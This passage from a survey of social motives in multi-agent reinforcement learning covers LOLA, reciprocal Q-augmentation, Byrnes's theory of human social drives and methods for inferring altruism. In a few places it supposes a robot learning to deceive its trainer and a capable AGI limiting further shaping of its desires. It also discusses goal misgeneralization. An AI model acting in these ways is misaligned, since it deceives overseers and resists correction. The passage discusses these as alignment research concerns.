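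An agent can also have a selfish reason to encourage cooperation. In 2018, Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy θ₁ to increase its return against the partner's current policy θ₂. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where J₁ is its own return and Δθ₂ is the partner's next learning step. That step depends partly on θ₁, so the agent takes into account what its behavior will teach the partner. Yang and colleagues' gift networks look ahead in a similar way, but a LOLA agent influences its partner through ordinary moves. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat.

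This approach has no social reward to remove. But its basic form needs access to the partner's policy parameters and requires a lot of computation for large networks. Altmann and colleagues therefore used published LOLA scores instead of running LOLA themselves. Those scores were lower than DRIVE's in two-agent Coins, but they measure cooperation, not resistance to exploitation. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, which builds on the same idea, provides more relevant evidence because its method scored highly in a Harvest test with two exploiters present.

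Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) proposed another approach, in which an agent learns a cooperative policy and a defecting one and switches between them according to what its partner does. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, developed a two-player version in which an agent needs only its own reward and learns both policies at once.

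Their agent has a Q-function, which estimates its future return from its own move and its partner's. It also learns to predict how the partner will respond to each move it might make. To estimate the partner's return, it swaps the two players' places in its own Q-function. The cooperative policy maximizes

own estimated return + α × estimated return in the partner's place

and the defecting policy subtracts the second term instead of adding it. The cooperative half is a social motive in all but name. It works much like a share in the partner's reward, except that the agent estimates that reward from its own experience.

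The agent starts by cooperating and keeps a running total of the reward it loses when its partner doesn't cooperate. If the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and tries cooperating again. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each defection by the partner adds 3 points to the total if only the current round is counted. With a threshold of 5 and a punishment of ten rounds, a partner that always defects could exploit the agent in only two of every twelve rounds.

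Morri and colleagues tested the agent against a selfish learner using PPO. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, they used the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each choose a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, with 2 added for the player who chose it and 2 subtracted for the other.

| Game | Returns without switching (agent / selfish partner) | Total with switching | Total for two selfish learners | Best possible total |
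|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.7 / 3.7 | 5.99 | 2 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 2.9 / 3.8 | 7.98 | 4 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 4.9 / 8.5 | 16.8 | 14 | 20 |

Without switching, the selfish learner exploited the agent, just as it would exploit an agent with a prosocial reward. With switching, the players' total reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma came close to 6, which is possible only if both almost always cooperate. The selfish learner's reward function had not changed, so it was cooperating because doing so now brought it more reward.

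The comparison favors reciprocity over unconditional concern for the partner, but it does not rank this method against LOLA. It also leaves out opponents designed to beat the switching rule, such as one that betrays the agent just often enough to stay below the threshold.

The advantage disappeared in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a 4 by 5 grid. The average total was 14 for two selfish learners, 18 when a selfish learner was paired with the purely cooperative agent, and 16 when it was paired with the switching agent. These differences are small compared with the variation between five training runs. The selfish partner cleaned most with the switching agent, but that agent also attempted far more attacks than agents trained with copies of themselves. A partner that eats while the other cleans may be doing its share, and punishing it can interrupt a useful division of labor.

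### How the motives have fared

The table covers the designed motives and Baker's randomized preferences. "Not checked" leaves open whether anyone has run the test.

| Motive | Selfish newcomers | Unfamiliar partners | Changed conditions | Social reward removed during further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in others' rewards | Failed in Harvest and the Prisoner's Dilemma; weakened in Clean Up | Mixed; strongest in Clean Up | Not checked | Not checked |
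| Guilt | Failed; selfish agents can exploit it | Not checked | Inconclusive; the tested weights failed before rewards changed | Not checked |
| Envy | Passed in one Harvest experiment, with one envious agent among four selfish learners | Not checked | Inconclusive for rescaled rewards; failed after retraining in a larger Harvest | Not checked |
| Social Value Orientation | Not checked | Not checked outside the training population | Not checked | Not checked |
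| Influence | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Reputation reward in Cleanup | Not checked | Not checked | Weakened by anonymity, in separately trained agents | Not checked |
| Rewards found by search | Individual networks failed to produce cleaning under random matching | Not checked | A reward learned from ranked episodes passed a test with new disruptions | Not checked |
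| Moral rewards | Most simple moral agents failed against selfish learners | Partly passed; a language model kept its rule with a random opponent | Mixed; the rule carried over to new games, but swapped labels misled the models | Not checked |
| Randomized preferences | Partly passed; agents defected more against constant defectors | Not checked beyond simple fixed programs | Not checked | Cooperation survived tests with selfish rewards; further training not checked |

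## Designed social motives compared with inherited ones

A designer can stop giving agents a social reward once training ends, whereas people keep their social drives for life. People inherit those drives through evolution, and language models learn some of the resulting behavior from human text. The agents in Cleanup and Harvest start with neither, so a researcher has to design their social motives. This gives the designer far more control, but a newly designed motive has not yet been shown to work in anyone.

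### What a designer can choose

Hughes and colleagues could give their agents only guilt or only envy, and so found that each suited a different game. They could also set the weight of each motive freely, and their best weight for envy was 100 times their best weight for guilt.

Another advantage is that agents can read each other's rewards exactly, while people have to guess how others feel. In *Social drives 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) describes how such guesses go wrong. He uses the term Sympathy Reward for the pleasure people feel when a friend seems happy and the displeasure they feel when a friend seems to suffer. Because this reward depends on how the friend seems, a person can avoid the displeasure without helping, by looking away, starting to see the sufferer as unimportant or as an enemy, or deciding that nothing is really wrong.

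A forager with a guilt penalty loses reward while a cleaner goes hungry, even if the cleaner is on the far side of the map. Other agents can't trigger the penalty by pretending to suffer, although people can manipulate a sympathetic friend this way.

Agents lose these advantages if they have to estimate each other's rewards. Byrnes notes that people tend to assume others feel as they would in the same situation, so they may offer the help they would want themselves. Mohamed and colleagues' agents made the same mistake when they applied a model of their own reward to agents that valued apples twice as much.

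Several designed motives, such as guilt and envy, borrow from research on people. Jaques and colleagues took the formula for their influence reward from information theory, which may help explain why it does not distinguish help from harm. But even a formula based on human data is not a copy of a human drive. Fehr and Schmidt's formula describes people's choices about money, and it could fit those choices well without describing what produces them in the brain.

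### The case for copying human drives

Byrnes (2022), in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, proposes two ways to shape the motives of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI with broad, human-like abilities. He focuses on AGI that learns much as the brain does. One path is to decide what the AGI should want and train it to want that. The other is to work out which innate drives lead people to behave morally, edit them, and build them into the AGI's reward function. He recommends pursuing both for now.

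His main argument for the second path is that it works in people, at least sometimes, because human drives lead them to act altruistically. Nothing in nature similarly shows that anyone can specify an intelligent agent's goals in advance. He also doesn't think a good upbringing could replace the drives. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, and some of those people have been badly injured.

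Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* argues that AI research has largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but has neglected training signals, including rewards, and could learn about them from the brain. The brain probably has many specialized training signals that evolved to teach an animal what it needs to know.

In Byrnes's theory of inherited social motives, a single brain circuit produces four kinds of reward. Which kind a person feels depends on whether they see another person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about them.

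| | The other is not thinking about the person | The other is thinking about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: it feels good if the friend is happy | Approval: it feels good if the friend is impressed or grateful |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: it feels good if the enemy suffers | Provocation: it feels good to pick a fight |

In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes (2025) treats Approval Reward as central to human life. People can feel it when alone, because imagining a friend's reaction produces a fainter version of the same reward. He suspects that some people do this as many as 10,000 times a day. This imagined approval would explain why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching and feel at least slightly reluctant to break a rule even when they are sure to get away with it.

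Ordinary reinforcement learning may not produce this reluctance. Byrnes, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, imagines a trainer who secretly presses a reward button when they notice a robot following the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following rules, and to be willing to deceive. The agents that Vinitsky and colleagues trained on public punishment have a similar weakness, since they obey mainly to avoid fines.

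According to Byrnes, Approval Reward responds to a person's thoughts, while rewards in reinforcement learning almost always respond only to outward behavior and events. The influence reward is a partial exception when an agent calculates it from its own predictions of others, but even then it doesn't respond to what the agent is planning. Byrnes concludes that AGI based on reinforcement learning will lack Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately add it, and nobody yet knows how. Language models show some signs of it because they imitate people, though researchers disagree about whether this will last as models become more capable.

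The theory is still speculative. Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet found the groups of neurons he proposes for telling friends from enemies. Altruistic people are good evidence that some set of drives can produce altruism, but not that he has identified the right ones.

### Drives a designer might leave out

A faithful copy of human drives would include spite, since the circuit that makes a friend's suffering unpleasant also makes an enemy's suffering pleasant. It would also include favoritism. *Social drives 1* describes sympathy as strongest toward friends and people one admires, and gives indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example of its failure. Approval Reward has drawbacks too, because it encourages people to compete for status and credit, hide problems and flatter those with power.

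Byrnes would therefore edit the drives before installing them. He believes separate circuits produce compassion and schadenfreude, so a designer could weaken one and strengthen the other, perhaps beyond the human range. A simple way would be to make the AGI see everyone as a friend. But he expects side effects, and suspects some good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes describes a circuit that works partly by briefly simulating what another person feels. Leaving out a major emotion could disrupt this, so he thinks spite may have to remain at a very low level or be present only during training.

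A commenter on the same post raised a problem that makes spite look more useful. People may punish rule-breakers to win approval, but this works only if others already see punishment as a sign of support for the rule, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes replied that it could begin with ordinary conflicts, in which people get angry at those who make their lives worse. Others then learn to read anger as a sign of what the angry person values. On this account, norm enforcement grew out of the hostile drives that a designer would most want to remove.

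Byrnes argues that an AGI without spite could still stand up to bullies, because it would sympathize with their victims and could plan how to stop them. Hughes and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on how well the agent plans. Their agents needed envy to police one another in the Harvest game, but they learned by trial and error and did not foresee that a fine would protect the orchard. An agent that could foresee this might not need envy.

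Editing also weakens the original argument for copying people. If an AGI resembled people in every respect, a designer could predict its behavior from theirs. But a real AGI would probably lack a human body and childhood, might be far more intelligent, and would have only the drives that researchers had managed to understand. Byrnes suggests that researchers can realistically hope to find the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behavior. A designer would then need a theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral behavior, which Byrnes says has yet to be written.

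### Whether a reward is a motive

Whether designers copy a social reward or invent one, they usually hope that the agent will come to care about what the reward measures. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training on the reward won't necessarily have this effect. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person enjoys a pizza with friends, the reward may strengthen thoughts about pizza, such as "the pizza shop is nearby," rather than thoughts about reward.

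Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. The robot learns to recognize trash, pick it up and throw it away. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because training strengthened its habits of dealing with trash rather than a desire for reward.

Turner argues that selecting agents for getting a lot of reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is always the only red object in sight, an agent that seeks red objects will do as well as one that seeks the goal. He adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without making them care about that above all else.

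In Cleanup, an agent with a guilt penalty might learn to respond to inequality, or it might simply learn to clean the river when apples run low. Both policies could earn the same reward in training. Hughes and colleagues' agents could see a trace of every player's recent rewards, so a researcher could show a trained agent false traces while leaving the rest of its view unchanged. If the agent cleaned more when the traces showed it ahead, that would be evidence that it responds to inequality.

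Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something that only correlated with reward in training. Tennant and colleagues' language models behaved similarly when they kept choosing familiar action labels whose meanings had changed. That result comes from one small model, so it shows that the problem can occur with social rewards but not how common it is.

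A reward can also be a poor guide to what its designer wants, even if the agent pursues it perfectly. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. The reputation reward in Cleanup has this problem because it counts cleaning, which matters only because it makes apples grow. On a map where apples grew without cleaning, an agent would still lose reward for cleaning less than its group. A similar objection applies to human drives, since evolution favored them for their effects in our ancestors' environments.

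Byrnes, by contrast, defines reward as a signal inside the brain, so eating cheese when hungry produces a reward, but the cheese itself is not one. In his account, a drive is an innate circuit that produces such signals, and a desire is something a person learns to want because it came just before a reward. To support this view of reward, he cites a 2009 paper by Singh and colleagues, in which a penalty for thirst helped agents eat more. By his definitions, a guilt penalty that a program calculates at every step works like a drive, whether or not the agent learns to represent inequality.

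Both views therefore separate the reward from what the agent learns to want. Turner's argument is narrower, because he limits it to methods that directly adjust a network to make rewarded actions more likely, such as PPO, and he had not yet analyzed language models. Language models are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward that an untrained network would not have.

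Byrnes also argues that, in an agent that keeps learning, further learning removes a desire once it stops predicting reward. This supports the earlier argument that cooperation may fade once a designer removes the social reward. A very capable agent might resist such changes, however. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* discusses how an AGI could limit the further shaping of its desires, for example by deliberately avoiding certain experiences.

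A social term comes closer to a motive in the everyday sense when the agent uses it to decide what to do. Morri and colleagues' agent considers its partner's estimated return before each move, and Baker's agents have policies that take their social weights as an input. Most of the other designs use the social reward only during training.

### Inferring altruism from behavior

If a reward formula doesn't establish what an agent cares about, its behavior may provide better evidence. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to work out both an agent's own preferences and its concern for others from recordings of what it does. They assume that agent i, in a group of n, acts on

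reward of i = rᵢ + [λᵢ / (n − 1)] Σₖ≠ᵢ rₖ

Here, an agent's intrinsic reward r means its own preferences, without any social term. The altruism level λ is 0 for a selfish agent and 1 for an agent that gives others' average reward as much weight as its own. With a negative λ, an agent is rewarded when others do badly. If every agent has a λ of −1, their rewards, including the social term, always add up to zero, so the group can gain nothing by cooperating.

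Behavior in a single group can be ambiguous. A chef who keeps passing onions to a colleague who loves to cook may care about the colleague or may just like passing onions. If the chef stops when paired with someone who gets nothing out of cooking, concern for the first colleague becomes the better explanation, because the chef's own preferences haven't changed but helping now does less for the other person.

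Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this argument. Even if researchers know how altruistic the agents are, observing one group does not fully determine the agents' own preferences. The preferences that fit the observations can differ by potential-based shaping, which changes rewards without changing the best policy, so researchers cannot use behavior to tell them apart. But if researchers observe each agent in two groups where its partners behave differently enough, they can determine its altruism exactly and its preferences up to a constant. Adding one agent to the original n is enough to form the necessary groups. The proof assumes that agents respond to each other almost optimally, with random mistakes that follow a known pattern.

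The researchers then developed a method for finite recordings. It first estimates the agents' policies, then searches for preferences and altruism levels that would make those policies nearly optimal. They tested it on randomly generated three-player games and on a simulated kitchen in which two of three chefs worked at a time. In the table, 0 is a perfect estimate and 1 is the expected error of a random guess. MAMQL is an earlier method that the researchers adapted to estimate altruism.

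| Method | Altruism error, random games | Altruism error, kitchen | Error in partner's return, kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, several groups | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| New method, one group | 0.352 | 0.076 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one group | 0.855 | 0.080 | 0.450 |

Every method had the same total amount of data, so the improvement came from the variety of groups. However, varied groups were not always essential, since another method had an error of only 0.059 after observing one group in the random games. That method assumed the same kind of noisy decision-making that had generated the recordings, an advantage it would not have with people. It was also less reliable in games with four players.

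The last column of the table shows how well a chef did with a new partner that the researchers built from the estimates. They could set the partner's altruism to any level, although the original chefs were all selfish or slightly hostile. With the new method and several groups, the chef did almost as well as with a partner that knew everyone's true preferences. With MAMQL, increasing the partner's intended altruism did not help the chef and sometimes left it worse off, since an altruistic partner can do harm if it is wrong about what the chef wants.

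These tests used simulated agents that knew each other's preferences and treated everyone with the same degree of altruism. Many social motives depend on who the other person is. In Byrnes's theory, a person feels sympathy for friends and spite toward enemies, so no single level of altruism describes them. An agent that cooperates only with cooperators could look altruistic in one group and hostile in another, even if it cares only about its own reward.

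The method could still help determine whether a designed reward has become a motive. A researcher could train agents with a known weight on others' rewards, record their behavior in several groups, and estimate the weight from those recordings. If the estimate differed greatly from the original weight, the agents would probably have learned something other than the designed reward. A close match would show that the agents behave as if they had the motive, but not that their networks contain anything like it.

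### Who chooses the motive

So far the designer has wanted the whole group to do well, but a designer who owns only one agent may have different aims. Suppose two companies each build an agent to play the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, T = 4), where prosocial agents cooperate and selfish ones defect. If both companies choose prosocial agents, each earns 3. A company that switches to a selfish agent earns 4 and leaves the other with 0, and if both switch, each earns 1. The companies therefore face the same Prisoner's Dilemma as their agents. There was a similar temptation in the Melting Pot tests, where a selfish agent earned far more among cooperators than an agent trained on a shared reward did.

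Copying human drives would not remove this temptation. Byrnes expects competition to create pressure to replace "joyous, generous" AGIs with "ruthlessly competitive, selfish" ones, even if both kinds have drives based on human instincts. A company could also keep the generous drives but deliberately build in favoritism, for example by making an AGI treat only the company's customers as friends.

An owner can sometimes profit more from a prosocial agent than from a selfish one. As earlier examples showed, this can happen in a Stag Hunt, or wherever others respond to visible altruism by doing more themselves. Selfishness may also bring no advantage against agents that retaliate, such as the one built by Morri and colleagues.

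A company could try to win others' trust by publishing its agent's reward function, but others would have to trust that the company had used that function to train the agent. Villin and Dimitrakakis' approach might let them check the agent's behavior instead. They would need many recordings of the agent in different groups, and the company could still retrain it afterwards.
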